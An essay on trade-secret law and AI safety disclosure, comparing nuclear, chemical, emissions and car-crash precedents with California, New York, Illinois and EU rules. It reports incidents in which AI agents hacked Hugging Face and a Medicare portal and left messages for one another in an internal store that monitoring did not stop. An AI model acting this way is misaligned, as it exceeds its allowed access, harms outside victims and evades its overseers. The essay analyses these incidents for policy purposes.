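News of an incident can also prompt rivals to check their own systems. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee about one such check. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he or she said, Anthropic reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites. A competitor did use the bare news of an incident, then, but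 it is hard to call this a competitive advantage that OpenAI lost, because a developer that hid an incident would benefit from its rivals' ignorance only if they later had the same accident.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Two incidents involving OpenAI agents show how much developers and victims disclose in practice. One is the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. In the other, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates in the table come from OpenAI, Fortune (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

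| Date in 2026 | Incident | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | A break-in at the company |
| July 21 | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| By July 29 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its technical account of the attack |
| August 5 | Hugging Face | OpenAI, at a security conference | How its agents had worked together |
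| August 26 | Hugging Face | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research | Reports of 37 and 91 pages |
| September 10 | Medicare | OpenAI, by email to the agency that runs the portal | The portal's weakness and what the agent had read |
| Late September | Medicare | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | The breach, in general terms |
| November 23 | Medicare | The minister for government services | Almost 100 pages of official emails and texts |

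Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it publicly before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, the main fact left for OpenAI to disclose was that its models had carried out the attack, which it told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

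OpenAI's August report disclosed much more than the event itself. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal software store since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. These facts are embarrassing, but a competitor could do nothing with them. The report also explains how OpenAI's test environments obtained software and discloses that many of them shared one credential. A rival wouldn't copy that arrangement, and OpenAI began removing the shared credential in early July. The information is worth more as negative know-how, because a developer about to build something similar could avoid the mistake.

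OpenAI nevertheless published the lesson, writing that it did so "in the spirit of sharing lessons." Its introduction and its account of the events before the attack contain no claim of confidentiality. Publication makes it harder for the next developer to argue that disclosing a similar cause would ruin its business, though, as with published test scores, it doesn't prove that the information was worthless to rivals.

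Competitors may have been more interested in a passing remark about the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as a highly capable research model, "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol," that only OpenAI's staff used. Rivals thereby learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model, roughly how large it was, and something about its hacking skill. OpenAI could have left out the comparison of scale without telling the public any less about the attack.

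OpenAI also asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research (another AI safety research group), to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91 pages leave out the warning signs of May and June, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of those. A company that commissions a review can limit its scope this way without calling anything a trade secret.

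The Medicare incident is a better test of the definition because the victim didn't know about the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12 but did not email the agency, Services Australia, until September 10. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So for about four weeks, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about it.

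The details of the breach would still have been of no use to a rival. The breach was partly caused by the portal, an outdated government system, and learning about its faults would hardly help a competitor build a better model. Criminals could have used the details until officials took the portal offline on September 15, which was a security reason for keeping them private until then. Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he gave no commercial reason.

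In the published accounts of this incident, the government asked for confidentiality. On September 18 a minister's staff noticed news reports that OpenAI planned to disclose some incidents within six business days. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, then wrote that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI make nothing public "without mutual agreement." Such an agreement wouldn't have made the breach either party's trade secret.

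Officials had briefed ministers that the impact was low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI as saying that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as the company's review could tell, no patient records. While apologising, the company volunteered information more valuable to a competitor than anything about the portal. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now spent a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on improving alignment, which could help a competitor plan its own budget.

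### When the cause reveals the design

A developer's best argument for secrecy is that it can't explain an incident honestly without showing how its systems work. The new monitor in the invented example, which compares agents across tests, might have taken months to design. A detailed account of why the old monitor failed and how the new one detects cooperation between agents would let a rival build a similar one much sooner. That account could be a trade secret under any of the modern definitions. The sentence "we now compare agents across tests" would be a much weaker candidate, like the bare mention of a prompt in line (b).

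Waymo, the driverless-car company, made a similar claim in California. When it applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit, it marked parts of its application confidential. Someone then requested the records and challenged Waymo's redactions. In January 2022 Waymo sued to stop the department from releasing the records unredacted.

In its 2022 suit against the California DMV, Waymo was mainly defending its methods, including how it investigates crashes. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) describes the records as Waymo's permit application and its answers to follow-up questions. They covered how the vehicles drive, how they interact with support staff, and business processes built on years of experience. CleanTechnica's *Waymo sues the California DMV to keep driverless crash data secret* (2022) called the records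 crash data, but it also reported that Waymo wanted to protect its internal processes for assessing and correcting the circumstances that lead to collisions. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Waymo claimed the date or place of a crash as a trade secret.

California law gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse to disclose it, unless secrecy would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice," and the privilege also applies under the state's public records act. Judge Shelleyanne Chang granted a preliminary injunction, finding it very likely that Waymo would win. But the department had not opposed the injunction, and the person who wanted the records never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identified as a key factor. The judge therefore accepted only provisionally, and on Waymo's evidence alone, that Waymo had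 trade secrets. Nobody argued that hiding the cause of a collision might be unjust to other road users, and an AI developer relying on the same privilege should expect to face a similar argument.

The dispute over Tesla's crash reports more directly concerned the facts of accidents. The *Washington Post* sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency in the airbag case, for records of crashes involving vehicles with driver-assistance systems. Tesla objected that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*.

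A federal judge in Washington gave each side part of what it wanted on March 25, 2026, as summarised in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026):

- The agency could withhold the versions of Tesla's hardware and software and the written narratives of its crashes.
- It had not justified withholding the conditions in which Tesla designed its system to operate, so that question stayed open.
- It was wrong to redact what other manufacturers had reported, because their requests for confidentiality did not by themselves prove that they kept the information private.
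- It had to explain more about drivers' privacy before the judge could decide on the locations of crashes.

The judge treated the versions and narratives as confidential commercial information, not trade secrets. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the reason was competitive harm. It would have been hard to argue that they were trade secrets under the D.C. Circuit's definition in the airbag case.

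This ruling is the best authority for the view that accounts of accidents can help competitors, and it also bears on whether victims' knowledge of an incident affects its confidentiality. The *Post* argued that Tesla's drivers could already see individual data points on their phones or their cars' screens. The judge answered that this did not end the confidentiality of the combined data held by the agency. A rival could do very little with a single report, but with many reports, each showing the software version and what went wrong, it might work out whether a new version performed better than the last.

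The same would be true of AI incidents. Hugging Face knows what happened to it, but only OpenAI knows the whole list of its agents' misconduct. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A competitor that had every report, sorted by model and date, could estimate how quickly OpenAI's controls were improving. A developer might therefore have an argument for protecting the collection, but it would have little reason to withhold line (e), which records one incident and doesn't name the model.

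Companies can also resist requests for details that people have already guessed. In *Greenspan v. DOT*, another case about Tesla records, a federal judge accepted in September 2025 that public data might make releasing the withheld data more harmful, because competitors could combine the two. The judge also observed that confirmation by the company "can be informative in itself," according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). That reasoning concerned confidential information in government files. Trade-secret law gives less protection to facts that rivals already know, but a developer could still claim that rumours about a cause had not made it generally known.

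Tesla has kept asking for confidentiality. About two weeks before the ruling, it sent the agency a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for everything it had marked as confidential in a submission about eight incidents.

### Candid reports from nuclear plants

The case that companies cite for keeping incident reports private did not involve a trade secret. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit consortium of American nuclear utilities, collected frank comments from plant employees and compiled them into reports on safety and reliability. Cowen explains in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the institute voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them without its consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested the reports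 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the commission refused.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the commission in 1992, holding that the Act protects any commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public (Environmental Law Reporter, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992). The reports therefore stayed private as confidential commercial information, and the court didn't need to decide whether any rival could profit from them.

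The argument for this result is that confidentiality produces better reports. An employee who expects to read her comments in a newspaper will say less about what her colleagues did wrong, and a consortium that expects publication may stop sharing its reports with the regulator. The regulator would then know less, and the public would gain nothing. The same worry applies to AI incidents, since an engineer might hesitate to record that staff saw a warning and let an evaluation continue if she knew it would be published.

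The government can make reporting compulsory, as California now does for the most serious AI incidents. A regulator that can demand a report doesn't need to promise secrecy to get one. The D.C. Circuit accepted part of this reasoning when it limited its broad rule to voluntary submissions. After the ruling, the Department of Justice told agencies to keep applying the older, stricter test to information that companies had to supply.

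The distinction between required and voluntary filings matters less today. Since *Argus Leader* in 2019, information that a company must file can also be confidential if the company keeps it private, and Tesla's crash narratives were withheld from the *Post* on that basis. The candour argument survives in a different form. The judge in the Tesla case said that disclosure must threaten real harm to a company's business interests and so dissuade others from submitting similar information. That is an odd requirement for crash reports, because the agency orders manufacturers to file them.

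A duty to report is a better answer to the candour argument for some parts of an incident than for others. A company can still file two careful sentences, and a penalty for late filing won't make its engineers frank about the cause. Frankness matters much less for what happened, to whom and when, because a regulator can check those facts against the victim's records. A sensible rule would therefore publish those facts and protect the employees' statements, at least for as long as the regulator needs them. The candour argument is not a reason to hide line (e).

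Secrecy in the nuclear industry also made it harder for the public to learn of safety problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 12 cases in two years in which the commission decided not to issue its own notice of a safety problem because the industry's institute had already warned the plants (*NRC's Relationship With INPO*). The commission's notices were public and the institute's reports were not, so the public might not have learned of these problems. Public Citizen later compared 56 of the institute's reports with the commission's own assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the commission had failed to address issues raised in all eight areas that the institute evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen was not a neutral reader, since it had fought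 to obtain such reports, but it could make the comparison only because it had seen them.

OpenAI's experience in Australia also offers some evidence about voluntary reporting. The company had a private way to tell the government but was slow to use it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" and that mandatory disclosure would set "clear expectations." The company then changed its practice and reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, before any Australian law required it. A parliamentary inquiry was under way and the Medicare breach was front-page news, so public exposure may have contributed as much as the new policy to the prompt report.

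## Should health and safety information be open to trade-secret protection at all?

Some risk findings are probably trade secrets under current definitions. One example is the failed safeguard, in which four months of refusal training hardly changed how often a model completed a simulated attack. A rival that knew the result could avoid repeating the work, but customers have at least as good a reason to want it. Legal scholars have disagreed for more than forty years about whether the law should protect information like this, mostly in the context of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Strategy Committee raised the same question in a draft paper for US federal agencies, *Trade Secret Protection for Health, Safety or Efficacy Data: Is it in the Public Interest?*

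### The free-rider argument

In 1980, the American law professors Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro examined the case for secrecy in the *Harvard Law Review*. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA required manufacturers to submit safety studies before the agencies would decide whether a drug or pesticide could go on sale, and the manufacturers didn't want the public to see the studies. *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*, a summary of the article published that year in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, sets out the reasoning on both sides.

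Safety studies are expensive. If an agency publishes them, a competitor can use them to win approval for a chemically identical product, in the United States or abroad, without spending a similar amount. When no patent covers the chemical, the cost of the studies may be the only thing that keeps copiers out until the first manufacturer recovers its investment. Patents often gave less than the full seventeen years of protection after approval, because companies usually file for them years earlier. A manufacturer that expects this may develop fewer new chemicals.

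McGarity and Shapiro weighed this against the benefits of publication. Outside scientists could check the agencies' judgements. Consumers could decide for themselves whether to take a risk that an agency had accepted on behalf of a large and varied group. Companies wouldn't need to repeat one another's tests, some of which put human volunteers in danger, and researchers would know about findings relevant to their own work. McGarity and Shapiro concluded that publishing everything would be better than publishing nothing, if those were the only choices. Patents and imperfect competition still protected manufacturers, and the industry had not shown that its profits were so low that it needed secrecy. They put the burden of proof on the industry because only it had the figures.

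They still wanted to prevent free riding, so they proposed that Congress make all testing data public but stop agencies from relying on one company's data to approve a rival's product until a set period had passed. The public could read a study immediately, but a rival would have to wait or pay for its own. They preferred this to a system in which copiers pay for the data, because that would require officials to decide what counted as a safety study, what it was worth, and how several copiers should split the cost.

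They also blamed the agencies for part of the problem, writing in a passage Boyd quotes that agency rules had "uncritically labeled health and safety data as proprietary". They objected that agencies had borrowed the 1939 Restatement's broad definition of a trade secret from private disputes, an objection the D.C. Circuit also made three years later in the case about lens implants.

Another argument for secrecy is that a company expecting to publish whatever it finds may run fewer tests or write vaguer reports, much as the nuclear plant employees might have been less frank. Mary Lyndon's 1989 article on the economics of chemical toxicity data gives a reason to doubt that secrecy does much to encourage testing. She treated the shortage of such data as a market failure. A company gains little from studying the hazards of its own chemical, because a reassuring result is hard to profit from and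 an alarming one reduces sales. If she is right, companies test mainly because a law or the threat of liability makes them, and ending secrecy would reduce testing less than removing those legal pressures would.

### What sellers must tell buyers

*The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) focuses more on who should decide whether health and safety information can be kept secret. Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislatures may require companies to reveal almost anything about what they sell, and that American courts accepted this even in the early twentieth century, when they were often hostile to economic regulation.

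In 1919 the maker of Mary Jane, a corn syrup product, argued before the Supreme Court that a state labelling law took its secret formula. The Court answered that no manufacturer had a constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information of what it is that is being sold". In 1937 it upheld a South Carolina law that required fertiliser makers to list their detailed ingredients on the label, even though the manufacturers said they had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and nobody claimed that the fertiliser was dangerous. Kapczynski concludes from these cases that a state may require disclosure as a condition of sale whenever the information helps the public understand the nature of the product, even if the information is a core trade secret. The state doesn't have to prove danger or fraud. She adds that companies have long been liable for failing to warn customers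 about risks, and that they cannot avoid this liability by arguing that the warning has competitive value.

A federal appeals court in Boston took a different view in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the additives in cigarettes if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The controlling opinion accepted that the public had a credible interest in knowing, but considered "could" too lenient a standard given how much the manufacturers stood to lose. Kapczynski thinks the judges were wrong and points out that they did not cite the fertiliser case. An AI developer could use the judges' reasoning against a law that made every test result public on the chance that somebody might benefit, but would have more difficulty using it against a law limited to tests for catastrophic risks.

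Kapczynski's rule also has a gap for AI. It is based on the idea that a company can keep its recipe secret by not selling the product. This works for a model on sale, but an assessment of internal use may concern a model that is never sold. A legislature that wanted line (c) of the invented summary, the rating of risk from internal use, published would do better to rely on its general power to protect public safety.

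She concedes that a government could use this power unwisely and weaken companies' incentives to gather data or invest, but answers that in a democracy the public should decide whether to take that risk. That may be right, but it doesn't settle what the public should decide, so legislators still have reason to consider the free-rider argument.

### Competitors and everybody else

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) takes up a question Kapczynski leaves open, which is what secrets officials should reveal and to whom. Morten argues that most federal agencies may already lawfully disclose at least some of the true trade secrets in their files, though certain statutes forbid it, notably the one governing the Federal Trade Commission. Where no such statute applies, he compares disclosure to eminent domain, in that the government may have to pay but trade-secret law doesn't stop it.

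His example from 1941 closely resembles an AI incident in which explaining the cause would reveal the design. Food and Drug Administration inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop had put tableting machines for two drugs side by side, so workers could easily mix up the drugs. The company tried to keep its manufacturing process and its problems secret, and falsely told the agency that only one batch was affected. The agency publicized the contamination and specific details of the process that had contributed to it. It then imposed manufacturing controls on the whole industry, and these developed into today's rules on good manufacturing practice.

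Morten's main premise is that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from using a company's information. Scientists, journalists and labour groups rarely want to compete with the company, so they can learn a great deal from a secret without destroying its commercial value, provided rivals don't get it too. The Freedom of Information Act makes this difficult, because an agency that must release a record to one person must release it to everyone, including the company's competitors. Agencies and courts therefore tend to prefer secrecy.

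When an agency discloses information on its own initiative, it can set conditions. Morten proposes "bounded gardens," where only approved readers may see the information. Applicants would explain who they are, what they want to find out and how they will keep the material secure. They would then sign a contract that might ban commercial use, require them to report any danger they discover, and let the agency review what they write before publication. Technical limits would also restrict what they could learn. For example, an environmental group could ask the EPA whether the fluid at a particular fracking site contained a certain chemical, and the agency could answer without revealing the whole formula. American and Canadian health agencies already share sensitive medical data in similar ways.

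An AI regulator might find it harder than a pesticide regulator to choose who can read the findings. Someone who studies the toxicity of pesticides is unlikely to start a pesticide company, but AI researchers often move between universities, evaluation groups and developers. A researcher who takes a job at a rival would still know which safeguard failed, even if she were banned from using the information commercially. Morten's legal argument also doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns federal agencies. SB 53 sends reports to a state office that may show the internal-use material only to staff who need it, so California would have to pass a new law to give selected outside researchers access.

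### Three proposals

These scholars' ideas, and the laws that resemble them, amount to three different proposals. Legislators could exclude health and safety information from the definition of a trade secret. They could leave the definition alone but override it, so that the information becomes public anyway. Or they could give controlled access to approved readers. The failed safeguard would come out differently under each:

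| Proposal | Is the result still a trade secret? | Could the developer sue a rival who stole it? | Who could read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No | Not under trade-secret law | Nobody new, unless another law requires publication |
| Override | Yes, until publication | Only for a theft before publication | Everybody |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | Approved readers |

Excluding health and safety information from trade-secret protection would not by itself make it public, because a company can keep information private whether or not it is a trade secret. Exclusion matters for disclosure when another law requires publication but exempts trade secrets, as SB 53 does. A developer would also lose its trade-secret claim against an employee who sold the information to a competitor, even though the sale would not inform the public.

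Nevada's legislature excluded certain drug prices from its definition of a trade secret, and the pharmaceutical industry sued, calling this a taking. According to Kapczynski, state officials then reinterpreted the law to forbid disclosure of anything that counted as a trade secret, and the industry settled.

California's 2013 law on fracking and similar treatments of oil and gas wells has been more durable. It lists information that nobody may protect as a trade secret, including the identities of the chemicals in the fluids, their concentrations, pollution monitoring data, and "health and safety data" about the fluids. The exclusion applies only to this industry, and the Civil Code's general definition of a trade secret is unchanged. Kapczynski, relying on another scholar's survey, writes that every state lets fracking companies withhold chemicals they consider trade secrets, and she cites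 the California section only for the duty to report to regulators. Her claim about every state is hard to reconcile with the wording of California's list. If the state's legislators copied the phrase "health and safety data" into SB 53, a developer could no longer redact the failed safeguard as a trade secret, though it might still be able to redact it on security grounds.

### Emissions in American and European law

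American environmental, health and safety statutes treat confidential business information very differently, as Steinzor and Shudtz showed in a comparison for the Center for Progressive Reform. The Toxic Substances Control Act overrides secrecy for many safety studies, and the Clean Air Act does so for emissions. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to make the records it collects from polluters available to the public, except where a company shows that this would divulge trade-secret methods or processes. The exception doesn't cover emission data, so the EPA publishes the quantity of a gas leaving a chimney even if a competitor could learn something valuable about the factory from it.

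The EPA's regulations define emission data as the information needed to determine the identity, amount, frequency or concentration of what a source has released, and a general description of the source. The definition is much narrower for equipment that a company uses only for research and for products it hasn't yet marketed, where the data are public mainly to the extent that the agency needs them to show whether the source complies with its limits.

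An AI law that followed this approach would probably make line (e) public, the report that an agent reached an outside company's system, because the incident affected people outside the developer's premises. The case for disclosing line (a), the score from a simulated attack, would be weaker because the test looks more like laboratory research. A developer would presumably also argue that an unreleased model is a product not yet on the market. Applying the exception for such products to internal use would be a mistake, because an unreleased model caused the attack on Hugging Face. The exception makes more sense for a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

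The European Union goes further for emissions. A 2006 regulation requires EU bodies to presume that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests when the information relates to emissions into the environment. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), four members of the European Parliament sought unpublished cancer studies of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority had withheld large parts of the studies to protect the companies that owned them.

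The EU's General Court ruled against the authority. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release into the environment is a normal result of use rather than a hypothetical one. The court also held that the public is entitled to know what a company emits and how those emissions may affect the environment. The studies therefore related to emissions, and the authority had to disclose their methods and experimental conditions as well as their results. The judges did not weigh the companies' losses, because the regulation already gave disclosure priority for information on emissions.

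An override of this kind is compatible with European trade-secret law, because the EU Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosure as lawful when EU law requires or allows it (Margoni and King 2026). In the United States, a company can argue that an override takes its property, and this argument sometimes affects how a judge reads the statute. Kapczynski cites a 2016 ruling in which a federal court denied a nonprofit access to water pollution data, partly because a broader reading of the Clean Water Act might have amounted to a taking.

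Courts could also weigh each case separately. In 2018 Washington State's highest court thought Lyft's data on pickup and drop-off locations were probably a trade secret, but held that Lyft could block their release only by showing that disclosure was clearly not in the public interest and would do substantial and irreparable harm. *Striking a Balance* (2011), an article in the *Iowa Law Review*, proposes a related test for information that the government demands. The company would first prove that it has a trade secret and would suffer harm, the government would then show relevance and need, and a judge would weigh the harm against the need and set the terms of any disclosure.

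Weighing the interests case by case tends to favour the side whose interest is more immediate, concrete and better funded, usually the company. A developer can calculate the cost of four wasted months of training, but the public's gain from learning that a safeguard fails is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know there was a hearing. A rule that settles the matter in advance for a narrow class of facts, as both emissions rules do, avoids this bias.

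### Public-interest exceptions for AI

Kilic wants trade-secret law to have public-interest exceptions in AI, partly because trade secrets lack the clear limits and exceptions that apply to other intellectual property, such as copyright. It has become easier for companies to claim secrecy for source code, algorithms, data sets and training materials, and harder for outsiders to dispute those claims. She sees this as an obstacle to testing AI systems for bias and to making policy about them.

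Her proposal leaves open how an exception would work. In copyright, an exception usually protects someone who has already used the work. A similar exception for trade secrets would help an evaluator whom a developer sues for publishing that the safeguard failed, but it wouldn't require the developer to disclose the result. The EU directive already protects some people who reveal secrets to expose wrongdoing or to defend a legitimate interest. To give the public regular information about catastrophic risk, a legislature would also need to impose a duty to disclose.

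Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, agree that the public understands too little about AI but oppose carving areas of public interest out of trade-secret protection. They expect carve-outs to create uncertainty, cover too much and be ineffective.

All three problems could arise if a legislature removed protection from "information about catastrophic risk". Nobody could be sure whether the phrase covered line (d), the share of research that the model leads. The phrase might also cover the developer's best new method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is plainly information about catastrophic risk but is also what trade-secret law should protect. And because a carve-out applies only to what somebody has written down, a developer could satisfy the law by writing only a few uninformative sentences.

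Their criticism seems right about broad carve-outs but less convincing about narrow ones. The Clean Air Act, for example, uses a definition that an engineer can apply. A law that removed trade-secret protection only from each test's outcome, the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on would leave little room for argument about what it covered, without affecting protection for the training method.

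Keller and Aplin propose instead involving third parties in AI transparency and having institutions act as stewards of the public interest. This would be more flexible than a statutory list, because an outside reviewer can ask follow-up questions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show some of what such participation might achieve, but Anthropic decided what METR could include. Stewards would need a legal right to enter and to speak, and legislators would then have to define what stewards may see, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that Keller and Aplin want to avoid.

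Other writers on AI also seek a middle position. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, Villasenor defends trade-secret rights in AI algorithms, even ones whose designers can't explain how they work. But he argues against a maximalist view of those rights and thinks companies can make the disclosures that regulators require without giving up their secrets. Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, complains in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the EU's AI Act fails to separate publication from confidential disclosure to regulators. Rivals could exploit what a company publishes, but they learn nothing from what an official reads under a duty of secrecy, so an objection to publication shouldn't count against confidential disclosure.

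Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case in which a credit-scoring company refused to explain its scoring to a customer. The EU's Court of Justice held that a supervisory authority or a court, rather than the company, must decide whether a trade secret justifies the refusal. That principle would improve any of the three proposals, since each requires someone to separate protected from unprotected information.

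### Where the comparison with chemicals strains

The free-rider argument is much weaker for AI than for chemicals, except for findings about techniques, such as the failed safeguard. Each model needs its own tests, and none of the frontier AI laws makes a release depend on approval, so a waiting period like McGarity and Shapiro's would have no approval to delay. In *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, Levine sees another difference that favours disclosure, which is that information about an AI system doesn't necessarily reveal its inner workings, whereas publishing a fracking formula reveals the secret itself.

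The worry that companies will test less is stronger for AI. A regulator can tell a pesticide manufacturer which studies to submit, but SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. A developer that fears publication can therefore run fewer tests or easier ones. Legislators who want to remove protection from risk findings should also set a minimum standard of testing, or developers may disclose more of what they find but test less thoroughly.

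Toxicity is also easier to measure than the risk from a model. If a dose of a chemical kills half the rats in one laboratory, a similar dose should kill about half in another. A model's risk rating depends on judgements about attackers, safeguards and abilities testers may have missed. Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research, for example, rested mainly on a small staff survey. A developer could reasonably object that compulsory publication would make such a guess look like a measurement.

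But chemical risks can be contested too. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and that same year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to be. That disagreement gave people a reason to sue for the unpublished studies. Readers need the reasons and methods behind a rating even more when experts dispute it, so uncertainty is a better argument for publishing line (c) in full than for withholding it.

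Independent scientists can also buy glyphosate and run their own experiments, but they cannot buy a model that a developer uses only internally, or a public model without its safeguards. The developer may hold the only evidence of such a model's risks, which makes its secrecy more harmful to the public than a chemical manufacturer's.

The most awkward difference is that AI models change faster than pesticides. The judgment in *Hautala* came two years after the authority's refusal, and the studies were still useful because glyphosate had not changed. A developer might replace its model several times in two years, so a judge who weighed each request separately could easily order the release of a risk assessment for a model that nobody uses any more. Even Morten's application forms might take too long unless the regulator approved readers in advance. An automatic rule requiring disclosure of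 a short list of facts therefore suits AI better, even though it will sometimes expose a result that a judge would have protected. The developer also loses less from such a rule, since the commercial value of most of these facts would have faded within months anyway.

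## What do the frontier AI laws let companies withhold?

None of the three American frontier AI laws removes or overrides trade-secret protection for safety findings. Each lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, and none defines "trade secret". The European Union relies more on reports that a regulator reads in full.

As of December 2026, California's frontier AI law was in effect and New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois would not require developers to publish a safety framework (their written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028.

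The comparison below follows the wording of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the Code of Practice with the guide by Kodama and Chen.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
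|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Sent to officials in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Incident reports with causes; the full framework and model reports |
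| "Trade secret" defined | No | No | No | In the 2016 directive, not in the Code |
| Who judges a redaction | The developer, unless the Attorney General sues | The same | The same, with an auditor's comments | The developer, for the published summaries |
| Unredacted text kept | Five years | Five years | Five years; audit report while the model is deployed, plus five years | Incident records, at least five years |
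| Unredacted text shown | To nobody automatically | To nobody, unless a new rule requires it | To the auditor | To the AI Office |

### California's redaction clause

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The section allows redactions only where "necessary" to protect trade secrets or security, or to comply with another law.

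A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Suppose it redacts the finding that one safeguard, refusal training, hardly worked. It might explain that it removed the results of one training experiment because a rival could use them to avoid the same mistake. Or it might write only "trade secret" and argue that a longer explanation would reveal the secret. The statute doesn't specify how much explanation is enough.

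The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but no provision entitles an official to ask for it. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. A judge could then decide whether the hidden result was a trade secret, using the retained text as evidence. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million face no civil penalty.

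A developer can also avoid the redaction clause by leaving the failed safeguard out of its report, since SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and results. It then has no redaction to justify and no duty under this clause to keep the missing text. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that praised its safeguards but omitted this result might break the ban, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

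New York's law lets companies withhold slightly less than California's. In New York, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" each one. But New York's transparency reports, like California's, need only include summaries.

### Reports that nobody can request

Section 22757.13 covers information sent to the state. The reporting form for a critical safety incident has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't require the cause, so a developer could complete it without revealing anything a rival would pay for.

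The section nevertheless exempts the entire report from the California Public Records Act, along with the summaries of risk from internal use and reports from employees. (The codified section, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, has the same wording as the bill.) The exemption doesn't depend on what a report contains. If a journalist requested the invented quarterly summary, the state could withhold both the word "low" in line (c) and the details of the hacking tools in line (b) without having to decide whether either was a trade secret.

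New York and Illinois exempt the same two kinds of filing from their public-records laws, and Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers. The definition of a trade secret therefore hardly affects what the public can see of filings with the state, and matters most for the documents developers publish.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on access to public records. They justified exempting these reports on the grounds that disclosure might reveal information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold information about an ongoing attack or an unrepaired weakness, but a much weaker one for a two-year-old incident or a rating of "low", and the exemption has no time limit.

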